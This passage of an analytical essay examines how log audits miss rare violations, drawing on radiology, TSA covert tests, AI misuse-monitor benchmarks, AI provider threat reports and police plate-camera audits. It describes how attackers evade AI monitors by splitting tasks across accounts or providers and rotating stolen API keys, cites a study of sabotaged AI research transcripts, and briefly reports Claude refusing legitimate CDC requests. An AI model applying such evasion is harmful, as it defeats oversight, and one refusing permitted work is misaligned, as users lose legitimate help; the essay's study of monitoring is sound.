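The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake. False alarms were also lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%. This fits the idea that people become more reluctant to call something a target when targets are rare, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

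People miss extremely rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs studied players of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

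The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some earlier work attributed the misses to a habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. After an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed them mainly to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

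Most remedies have worked poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and others tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was giving people bursts of trials in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of the rare ones, though prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward.

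Planting cases may also help reviewers find real violations. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen and scattered extra trials with known targets among the real ones. In one experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68% to 76%, and false alarms stayed rare. But the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When students were looking for both a T and an O, and every planted trial contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Similarly, a hospital that planted only night-time lookups might make its reviewers better at catching those but no better at catching midday ones.

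However, planting cases (catch trials) does not replace a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

### From scans to logs

A log, like a mammogram, stays on the screen until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for signals that quickly disappeared.

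But a log reviewer has to judge what a request means, often using facts that are not in the record. Many misses will come from accepting a false excuse, which even an alert reviewer can do. Reviewers probably also tend to miss rare violations in logs, but the percentages from these experiments don't apply to log review.

If it does carry over, reviewers will do worst where violations are rarest. At the hospital, 16% of the flagged sessions that staff read were violations, so they saw examples of snooping regularly. In a random sample of unflagged sessions, they might read hundreds in a row without seeing any. The hospital needs that sample to put an upper limit on how many violations its filter missed, and a sensitivity measured on flagged sessions could be too high for unflagged ones. Planting a few violations in the unflagged sample would give a better estimate of reviewers' sensitivity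 there. An AI reviewer that judges each record separately should not have this problem, because earlier records don't affect its judgment.

### Covert tests at airports

The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security runs planted tests in which undercover investigators try to get simulated weapons or explosives past Transportation Security Administration screeners. The detailed results are classified, so the public knows the failure rates only from leaks.

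In 2015, ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. Even this small sample was enough to reveal a failure on this scale, since the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 88% to 99%. Good Morning America, citing an unnamed source, reported a failure rate of around 80% for another round in 2017. The two figures do not establish that screening improved, because the investigators may have used different items and methods.

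In response to the 2015 leak, the department quickly moved the TSA's acting head to another post and had screeners retrained. John Roth, then the inspector general, told Congress that the agency had begun a process of "critical self-evaluation" and that he hoped it would stop ignoring his office's findings.

DHS OIG (2017), the inspector general's public summary of later tests, reported weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. DHS OIG (2022) reported that tests of checked baggage screening found the same three kinds of weakness. An earlier baggage review, which ABC News also described, had found no noticeable improvement since 2009 despite $540 million spent on equipment and $11 million on training.

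The TSA also runs its own covert tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed 26 of them. According to HSToday, the GAO concluded in 2019 that the agency had become better at running the tests, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked.

A good test achieves little if the people responsible cannot read the result, as the latest round shows. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The inspector general issued the final report in November 2025, and the TSA had not sent its formal response, which was due within 90 days. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had testified that all the recommendations were already in place, but the inspector general wrote that his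 office had received no evidence of this.

### Measurements on AI logs

In December 2024, Anthropic published an early test of this general kind for Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic. Anthropic gave Clio 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This was useful evidence that Clio can identify common uses, but a tool could be 94% accurate and still miss all the violations if there were only a few.

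Newer tests directly measure how well monitors catch misuse, including misuse that no single message reveals. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each seem innocent. When the researchers allowed false alarms on up to 10% of innocent transcripts, an AI monitor that saw one message at a time caught 78% of these cases, and one that saw the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

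*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a much simpler filter, which matches suspicious phrases and adds up a score over the conversation. The filter caught 534 of 588 attacks spread over several turns and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations.

Misuse spread over several accounts is harder to catch. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first tested a monitor that judges each conversation separately. It caught almost all cyberattacks that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of those divided among accounts. They then built a monitor that groups related conversations from different users and judges them together. To test it, they hid the divided attacks in ordinary traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

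| Test | Where the misuse was spread | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues, one message at a time | One conversation | 78% | Up to 10% |
| Pramod and colleagues, whole conversation | One conversation | 96% | Up to 10% |
| *Peak + Accumulation* | One conversation | 91% | 1.2% |
| Brown and colleagues, each conversation separately | Several accounts | 55% | 1.5% |
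| Brown and colleagues, related conversations together | Several accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The last two rows come from streams with 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one. With ten, the grouped monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and the separate one caught 75%. Both raised false alarms on roughly 3% of innocent conversations. The advantage of grouping shrank as the proportion of innocent conversations grew, and real traffic may contain far more than 100 for each harmful one.

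Even false-alarm rates that look small, like the ones in these tests, would overwhelm reviewers of a large log. A rate of 10% would produce about a million false flags in a log of 10 million sessions. In the *Peak + Accumulation* test, 82% of flagged conversations were real attacks, partly because one conversation in 18 was an attack. If only one in 1,000 were, about 7% of the conversations flagged by the same filter would be real attacks.

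Whether some flags are false alarms depends on the rule being tested. Pramod and colleagues included transcripts in which the AI refused the harmful request. When it refused at the first harmful step, most monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts. The researchers count these flags as errors because the AI did nothing harmful, but an auditor testing a policy that forbids users from making such requests would count them as correct.

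There is less evidence about human reviewers. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people did little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, and the best AI models did somewhat better than people.

Researchers can also look for missed violations in real conversations without planting any. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one researcher read 29 chats to check what automated detectors had missed and found users mistreating the AI in four of them. The sample was small and not fully random, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 31%, or outside that range. Unlike a planted test, this method relies on the human reader to recognise what the detectors missed.

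### When planted cases differ from real ones

Planted violations may well be too easy to catch. The obvious way to write them is to copy cases the hospital has already caught, and its reviewers know how to recognise those kinds. The reviewers could catch 90% of the copies and still miss nearly all snooping of kinds they have never detected.

Planted cases can also be too hard. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, complained to Congress that covert testers know the agency's procedures and can hide items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could manage. His objection is fair if the failure rate is used to estimate how many ordinary passengers get a forgotten knife through. It is weaker if the concern is an informed insider, who may know the procedures just as well. The mammogram study had a similar problem, because its planted cancers included some that radiologists had overlooked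 the first time. Wolfe told WBUR (2011) that people should not treat the 30% miss rate as the hospital's normal performance. The comparison with 12% is more reliable, because both figures come from the same scans.

Reviewers may also behave differently if they know about the test. The radiologists had agreed to take part, though none reported recognising a planted scan during normal work. Airports in many countries deal with this by testing permanently. Their X-ray machines project fictitious weapons into images of real bags, notify screeners who spot one, and record each screener's results. Becker and colleagues suggest that the system might improve detection as well as measure it. If so, a hospital that planted cases for only one month could not assume that its reviewers stayed as alert afterwards.

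A fixed set of cases also cannot adapt to the audit, as an informed insider can. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on their benchmark does not show that a monitor can withstand a deliberate adversary. To test their own monitor against such adversaries, Brown and colleagues had six people attack it for two months with full access to its workings. The attackers found two weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve the design. Over the exercise, the monitor caught 82% of 644 sessions that used one type of attack and all 29 that used another. The researchers warn that an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence from it.

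## What AI providers' reviews have found and missed

Real logs don't come with a list of any violations they contain, so a provider that finds no misuse rarely learns whether it was right. Outsiders occasionally publish enough evidence to check a clean result, as they did with Microsoft's in 2025.

### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

Early that year, The Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. According to Fortune, the military could then cross-check that material with its own AI targeting systems. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts.

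In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that, after interviewing dozens of employees and reviewing documents, it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI technologies "to target or harm people in the conflict in Gaza". It had also found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers use software on their own servers, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies provide.

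In August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a much more specific account, based on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls into a separate area of Azure. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It was unclear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's recordings had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

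Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its external review had not found any. The army said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data.

Nine days after the articles appeared, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had so far found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting, including on the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services that a unit of the ministry had been using.

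The inquiry ended in June 2026, according to *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft kept the September findings and announced five sets of changes, including stricter checks before it signs national security contracts.

Harm, surveillance and breach of contract are separate claims, and the two reviews dealt with them differently. On breach of contract, Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service. Microsoft has been more guarded in its public statements.

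| Claim | First review, May 2025 | Second review, September 2025 and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The military used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza | No evidence | No published conclusion |
| The military used Azure for mass surveillance of civilians | No separate conclusion | Evidence supported parts of The Guardian's reporting |
| The ministry broke Microsoft's terms | No evidence | No explicit public conclusion, but Microsoft disabled services to ensure compliance |

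The second review therefore undermined the May conclusion about the terms of service but left the one about harm unresolved. To show harm, an investigator would have to connect stored calls to particular strikes or arrests, which would require military records that Microsoft does not have. OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident that led to harm, but its only evidence is The Guardian's article.

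### Why the first review missed it

The blind spots that Microsoft listed in May do not explain the miss, because the storage in the Netherlands was part of Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, and the first review could have covered it. In its May statement, Microsoft did not say whether anyone had looked at the ministry's files there. In its final summary, Microsoft stated that neither its staff nor its outside investigators had accessed the ministry's content at any point in the investigation. They had worked from Microsoft's business data, which in the second review included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

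Business records can show how much storage a customer bought, where the servers are and which AI services it used. They provide much less information about what the customer used these for. A bill for 11,500 terabytes could look the same whether the customer was storing phone calls, drone footage or backups. Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

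Microsoft had a good reason for those commitments, since banks and hospitals would have reason to leave a cloud company that opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper alleged misuse. But a company that keeps such commitments can report only that it found no evidence of misuse in its business records, which is a much weaker claim than finding no evidence at all.

Even so, the second review found support for the allegations without reading any customer content. One likely reason is that The Guardian had told the investigators what to look for. The May review had started from broad concerns about harm in Gaza, but by August Microsoft had the name of a unit, a type of data and the location of the servers. It described the new allegations as "additional and precise".

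Some employees may also have known more than they told headquarters. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the unit was storing, because they knew it had run out of server space for audio files. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. The subsidiary's head and several managers from its governance division left. Microsoft's final summary mentions none of this, but two of its changes address the same problem. Microsoft is reviewing how it oversees employees who hold foreign security clearances and has given staff a way to report concerns anonymously.

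A third review probably could not establish what the files contained. The ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform after Microsoft cut off the services.

### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic had even less to examine in the US military's use of Claude. It supplies models called Claude Gov to national security agencies, usually through partner companies. The US Department of War (the government's name for the Department of Defense since 2025) began using them in March 2025. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described Claude as "extensively deployed" there for work such as intelligence analysis. Anthropic's contract terms banned two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

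In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* reported that the military had used Claude during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done. A source said Anthropic was confident that the military had complied with its usage policy in all cases. Other sources told NBC News that Anthropic had high visibility into the military's use of Claude and had found no violation.

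Two months later, Anthropic described its position very differently. The department had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its two restrictions, and the company was challenging that label in court. The department argued, among other things, that Anthropic could interfere with its models during military operations. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic replied that once Claude is running in the department's classified systems, the company has "no visibility into how it is used" and no technical means of changing it or shutting it down.

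The two accounts might concern different systems. The April statement covers classified systems, but the department had also approved Claude for unclassified work, and the accounts don't conflict if the February sources meant only that work. But Axios noted that the military's most sensitive work takes place on classified systems, where Claude was then the only major model available. A claim about compliance "in all cases" would have to include that classified work.

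Anthropic might also have learned about classified use indirectly. It denies only "direct visibility" in a more detailed passage of its brief, and in February a spokesperson said the company worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance. A partner such as Palantir, which offers Claude within its own security products, could have assured Anthropic that the military was following the rules. In that case, the clean result was second-hand, and its value depends on what the partner could see and was free to disclose.

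Both accounts also suited Anthropic when they appeared. In February, while negotiating with the department, it benefited from showing that its restrictions worked in practice, and in April it needed to show that it could not interfere. The court record deserves more weight on the question of access, because the department had good reason to challenge it and the February claims came from anonymous sources. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists Anthropic's lack of direct visibility among the undisputed facts.

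If Anthropic could not see the classified logs, its review had no chance of detecting a violation in them. The formula for updating on a clean audit then leaves the probability of misuse unchanged. Readers may still think misuse is unlikely for other reasons, such as trust in the military's lawyers or Anthropic's partners, but Anthropic's review is not evidence for that belief.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's monitoring system records a risk score for each prompt, though Anthropic cannot access the scores and the system cannot block anything. If the prompts have survived, an auditor the department trusted could perhaps use the scores to choose which sessions to examine.

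The commercial version of Claude has stronger monitoring that can sometimes intervene in real time, but it can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial model refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Agencies that handle dangerous or secret material therefore have practical reasons to want a version with looser controls.

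In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the supply chain label, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both cases concern whether the government could lawfully apply the label, so neither ruling establishes whether the military kept to Anthropic's restrictions.

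### Use that a provider cannot see

Ordinary commercial use has gaps as well.

| Gap | What the provider still has | Who may hold the missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-retention contract | Billing data and any results from automated checks at the time | The customer, if it kept its own copy |
| Model on the customer's own servers | Sales or download records | The customer |
| Short retention | Recent records only | Anyone who saved the older ones |
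| Use split across accounts | All the pieces, under different names | The provider, if it can link the accounts |
| Use split across providers | One part of the project | The other providers |

Sampling cannot compensate for missing records. Suppose a provider logs 90% of sessions, and a clean random sample of them gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on their misuse rate. The sample provides no evidence about the unlogged 10%, all of which could involve misuse, so the upper limit for all sessions is about 10.1%. That is far higher than most people would consider plausible, but any lower limit requires evidence from outside the log.

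People who intend to break the rules may seek out unlogged routes. If 60% of misuse takes place on those routes, a log that covers 90% of all use would cover only 40% of misuse.

Short retention matters most when the first clue arrives late. Suppose someone misuses a model for 180 days, and a journalist alerts the provider 20 days after the misuse ends. If the provider keeps records for 30 days, it can examine only the last 10 days of misuse, or about 6% of the period. The Microsoft case took much longer to come to light. The unit had reportedly been storing calls since 2022, and The Guardian published its article in 2025.

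An attacker can evade competent reviewers by splitting a project across several AI providers. Suppose a reviewer needs to see three related requests to recognise an attack that takes six. An attacker who sends two requests to each of three providers will escape all three reviews, even if each provider reads its entire log. The providers could catch the attack only by sharing information.

Attackers can also use stolen credentials to hide their activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who collected API keys, the codes that let software use a model, from Anthropic's customers. One attacker rotated between stolen keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' rightful owners. Criminals also set up shops that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude. One shop stole its customers' Anthropic logins and secretly sent their requests to a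 different company's model, so those requests never appeared in Anthropic's logs.

### What log review has caught

Despite these gaps, providers have caught serious misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance and fraud.

In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. In another, Anthropic linked about 70 seemingly independent news websites to one account, which it traced to a French advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with political slants that changed to suit the audience and, apparently, the client.

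An AI provider can be unusually well placed to catch this kind of propaganda because it may see people plan a campaign and write the first drafts, while a social media company usually sees the campaign once people are posting the material. Anthropic judged that most of the content it found had drawn little or no real engagement, and it stopped several operations before they had built an audience. But it can't follow an operation once the material leaves Claude, so it relied on public sources and other companies' data to find out what happened next.

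Anthropic's February 2026 report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, shows what a provider can learn by comparing accounts. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build a competing model. The company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Anthropic connected the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. A reviewer who read the accounts one at a time would probably have missed the pattern. However, Anthropic is accusing its own competitors, and outsiders cannot check the logs.

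OpenAI also publishes its investigations. In an October 2025 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

### How cases come to light, and how late

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of cases: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The company doesn't always explain which one first brought a given case to its attention.

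| Case in Anthropic's September 2026 report | First clue | What is known about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | No start date given |
| Attacks on European political parties and media by one French-speaking hacktivist | Not given | The campaign ran for a month on stolen keys |
| Data theft by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Not given | One stolen key remained in use for about three weeks |
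| Russian espionage against Ukrainian and European targets | Not given | No start date given |

The radio case shows how much an outside tip can add. The operator published daily and had told Claude to remove stylistic signs of machine writing. The work looked like that of an ordinary local journalist. After the tip prompted a review, Anthropic found far more in the logs than the researchers could have seen from outside, including forged government documents and a scheme for scoring staff on their political loyalty.

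A review can detect misuse too late to protect the victims. The hacktivist had pursued 42 targets and broken into at least 14, taking about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. At one software company, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. A weekly log review would have found that theft days later, though it could still have helped warn the next victim.

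Propaganda cases can also take months to disrupt. Anthropic's report mentions that Russian state media produced false claims about Moldova's president before the country's September 2025 election. If they used Claude to produce those claims, at least two months passed before the earliest disruption the report covers.

The public finds out even later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the report came out on 10 September 2026, so readers may have learned of the earliest cases nine months after Anthropic stopped them. Before then, Anthropic shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

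Anthropic also reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and pointed to safeguards that greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain much of this result. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026, so the review period included less than three months of its use. Attackers who had built their tools around older models may not have switched by then.

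### Measuring how common misuse is

Investigations of individual cases cannot show how common misuse is, so providers also run studies that automatically classify many conversations, such as the 250,000 in Anthropic's election review. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Those users were in distress and had not broken a rule, but their conversations are similarly hard to count. OpenAI warned that when events are this rare, small changes in the method can have a large effect on the numbers.

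Even a random sample this large can easily miss a single operation. Suppose a provider handles 500 million conversations a week, and a propaganda network accounts for 250 of them. A random sample of 250,000 conversations would have about a 12% chance of including at least one from the network. That conversation might be a request to rewrite a news story in a different tone, which breaks no rule when seen on its own.

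A company can therefore truthfully report a very low rate of misuse and a major espionage campaign in the same month. The rate helps readers judge whether ordinary users often break the rules. The case reports are more informative about the danger from a few determined groups, although they cover only the groups that the provider caught.

### Why published cases give no miss rate

Published cases cannot show what share of misuse a provider misses, because the total amount of misuse is unknown. The cases in Anthropic's September report are also not a random sample of the misuse it caught, since Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel it has found.

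Anthropic's larger study of 832 accounts has the same weakness. It covered only a subset of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, those with enough detail for a thorough assessment of the attackers' techniques. Attackers who split their work into small pieces or stopped early would be less likely to leave that much detail. Readers can learn from the study how known attackers use AI, but they cannot work out how many accounts Anthropic banned in total or how many attackers escaped.

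A rise in published cases is also ambiguous, because it could mean more misuse, better detection, or a decision to publish more. The number of cases a company publishes is a poor measure of its safety, because a provider that barely looks for misuse will have few cases to report.

Providers could estimate their miss rate by comparing independent sources, as ecologists do to count wild animals. Ecologists mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a provider's filters find 60 harmful operations in a year. Outside researchers separately identify 20, including five that the filters had already found. The filters caught a quarter of the operations the researchers identified. If they caught the same share of all harmful operations, there were about 240. The two sources together found 75 of them and missed about 165.

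This works only if the operations one source finds are as likely as any others to be found by the other source. If both mostly catch careless groups, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The provider would also have to record which operations its filters had found before each tip arrived, and publish the overlap. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the attacker's name was public, so it would count as a case that outsiders exposed and the company's own system had missed.

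## Police searches of AI camera networks

Outsiders can rarely check an AI company's review of its own logs, but they can sometimes check a police department's review of its logs. Thousands of American police departments use plate-reading cameras like Alameda's, with AI software that lets officers look up where a car has been. The system records each search, and residents and journalists have used public records laws to obtain some of these logs, so they can repeat a department's audit on the same records.

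The most prominent supplier is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. According to a Washington Post investigation in the Philadelphia Inquirer, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, Flock has more than 120,000 cameras, which scan 20 billion license plates a month.

A department that uses Flock has one log of its own officers' searches and another of every agency's searches of its cameras. The second can be far larger. *Data update*, from HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that collects published logs, reports about 1.49 million searches of the cameras in Kyle, Texas, from January to mid-March 2026. Kyle's own police made 0.19% of them, and outside agencies made the rest. A clean audit of Kyle's officers would therefore leave out nearly all the searches of the city's cameras.

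### Pasadena's clean audit

In March 2026 an audit of the police licence plate reader system in Pasadena, California, found no evidence of misuse or unauthorised access. Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026) reported that the searches served legitimate purposes, such as finding stolen cars, and that officers had followed the access policy. The article doesn't mention how many searches the auditor read, how the auditor chose them, or how anyone checked that the stated reasons were true.

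The number of searches an auditor reads matters a great deal. Pasadena's officers made 18,648 searches in 2025, according to Pasadena Now's *Police Chief to Update Public Safety Committee on Flock* (2026). If an auditor read a random 300 of them, recognised all misuse and found none, up to about 185 of the year's searches could still be improper, at 95% confidence. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower that limit to 17. Pasadena also requires officers to enter a case number to use the system, which a reviewer can look up more easily than a reason such as "investigation".

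The city also reported that other California agencies made more than 5 million searches in 2025 that included Pasadena's cameras. An audit found no violations of two state laws. Senate Bill 34 bars departments from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, and Senate Bill 54 restricts help with immigration enforcement. The audit linked two searches, a tiny share of the total, to a federal police force that guards veterans' facilities, but did not count them as violations.

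Some kinds of sharing would leave no trace in such a log. Pasadena Now's *Public Safety Committee Raises Privacy Concerns Over Police Use of Flock Cameras* (2026) describes a committee meeting at which Vice Mayor Jess Rivas imagined a federal agent sitting beside a California officer who was running searches. Rivas raised this as a possible gap and did not allege that it had happened.

East Palo Alto, another Californian city, publishes more detail. *Monthly Flock audit* (Peardon, 2026), a memo to the police chief, reports that officers made 1,465 searches in March and that all were within policy, with "valid cases numbers and/or reasons". Readers therefore know how many searches there were and that the audit covered all of them. But "and/or" suggests that a search could pass with only a plausible reason, which the officer under review supplies. The memo is dated 1 April, the day after the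 audit period ended. At one minute per search, the review would have taken about 24 hours, so the investigator either worked on it during March or spent very little time on each search.

### The Tiburon re-audit

Tiburon is a small town in Marin County, near San Francisco. Its newspaper, The Ark, investigated whether outside agencies were searching the town's cameras for federal agencies. In response, Police Chief Michelle Jean audited the logs for July to December 2025 and acknowledged that 23 agencies had made potentially illegal searches.

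The Ark then obtained the logs for the same six months and repeated the audit. In an article that Local News Matters republished, it reported 16,029 potentially illegal searches by 41 agencies, 18 more agencies than the police had disclosed.

| | Police audit | The Ark's re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies identified | 23 | 41 |
| Searches identified | Not disclosed, but about 500 by The Ark's estimate | 16,029 |
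| What the auditor looked for in the stated reasons | Names of several federal agencies, Interpol and the word "federal" | More federal agencies, and task forces that include federal agents |

The Ark estimated that the department's keywords would match about 500 of the 16,029 searches, or 3%. Task forces account for most of the missed searches. Some California officers work in teams with federal agents and give the team's name as the reason for a search. The department did not look for HIDTA, a federally administered drug programme that officers cited in 4,220 searches, or for a Riverside County investigations bureau with federal agents on its staff. The sheriff's offices of Riverside and Orange counties made 15,478 of the 16,029 searches, and 39 other agencies made the rest.

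The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on whether task force searches break the law. Nick Hidalgo, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, argues that SB 34 forbids any sharing with federal officers, including those on a local team. Rick Navarro, police chief of neighbouring Mill Valley, says officers in such teams can use the data without sharing it with their federal partners. If Navarro is right, many of the 16,029 searches may have been legal, and the department's audit missed far fewer violations.

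Jean made a similar point about two searches by a Tiburon officer who was investigating mail theft and had mentioned the US Postal Service. She argued that naming a federal agency does not necessarily mean anyone shared data illegally. She is right, and her point applies to the whole re-audit. A keyword match is a reason to ask what the officer did with the data, which The Ark could not establish for thousands of searches.

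The list of agencies is stronger evidence that the police audit was poor. The list omitted 22 agencies that The Ark identified, and 18 of them had made searches containing the department's own keywords. An auditor who ran those keywords correctly would have found those 18, regardless of which laws apply to task forces. The Ark also could not verify five of the agencies that the department flagged. Jean did not explain the discrepancies.

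Tiburon now checks at least five of the more than 200,000 outside searches made each month. Staff who chose five at random each month for six months, and recognised every violation, would have about a 33% chance of finding at least one if all 16,029 searches were illegal. The chance would be about 1% if only the 500 or so that match the department's keywords were illegal.

In February 2026 Mill Valley's vice mayor told the city council that the city's reviews and audits confirmed there was no improper access. The Ark found 1,013 searches with federal links in October 2025, though Navarro denies that these amounted to sharing. In November the city cut outside access to six agencies, and The Ark found no such searches in November or December. A clean log is more convincing when a specific change like this can explain it.

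Departments sometimes find serious problems themselves. The City of Mountain View says its police chief turned off all 30 of its cameras in February 2026 after an audit the department started. In Oxnard, according to LAist, an audit found that a "nationwide query" setting had made the city's data available to federal agencies in early 2025. But the quality of these audits varies. A report published by the San Mateo County Superior Court found no current sharing with out-of-state agencies in the records it reviewed, but described local departments' audit materials as "inconsistent in scope and rigor".

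### Cleaner logs

The Ark could repeat the audit because officers had described their searches in their own words, such as "DEA assist". In December 2025 Flock changed this for California agencies. Officers now choose a crime category from a menu, and adding a description is optional. Flock also blocks certain words, including some related to immigration, from the reason field.

The block applies only to the label, so an officer who types "ICE" and gets an error can choose another category and run the same search. A keyword audit of 2026 logs would therefore probably find fewer matches than one of 2025 logs, even if officers' searches had not changed.

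The menu may still be better than free text for some purposes, since free-text reasons were often nearly useless. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says about 10% of all searches used to give only the word "investigation" as the reason, and a crime category might be more informative. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that 85% of searches there had a one-word reason and less than 3% were linked to a criminal case. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) describes an officer in Norfolk, Virginia, who repeatedly entered "la la la la" as the reason without anyone noticing.

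The Ark was able to test one specific reason. At about 3 a.m. one night in February 2026, a Tiburon sergeant ran 12 searches in half an hour and cited vehicle theft. The Ark checked police statistics, dispatch logs and a crime map, and found no stolen cars reported in Tiburon or neighbouring Belvedere for the dates the sergeant searched or the ten months before. The sergeant may have been looking for a car stolen elsewhere, which a case number could have confirmed or ruled out.

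Flock has also removed officers' names and the plates they searched for from the logs that departments use to review outside agencies' searches, citing officer safety and the integrity of investigations. Maass argues that the change breaks SB 34, which requires departments to keep a record of both.

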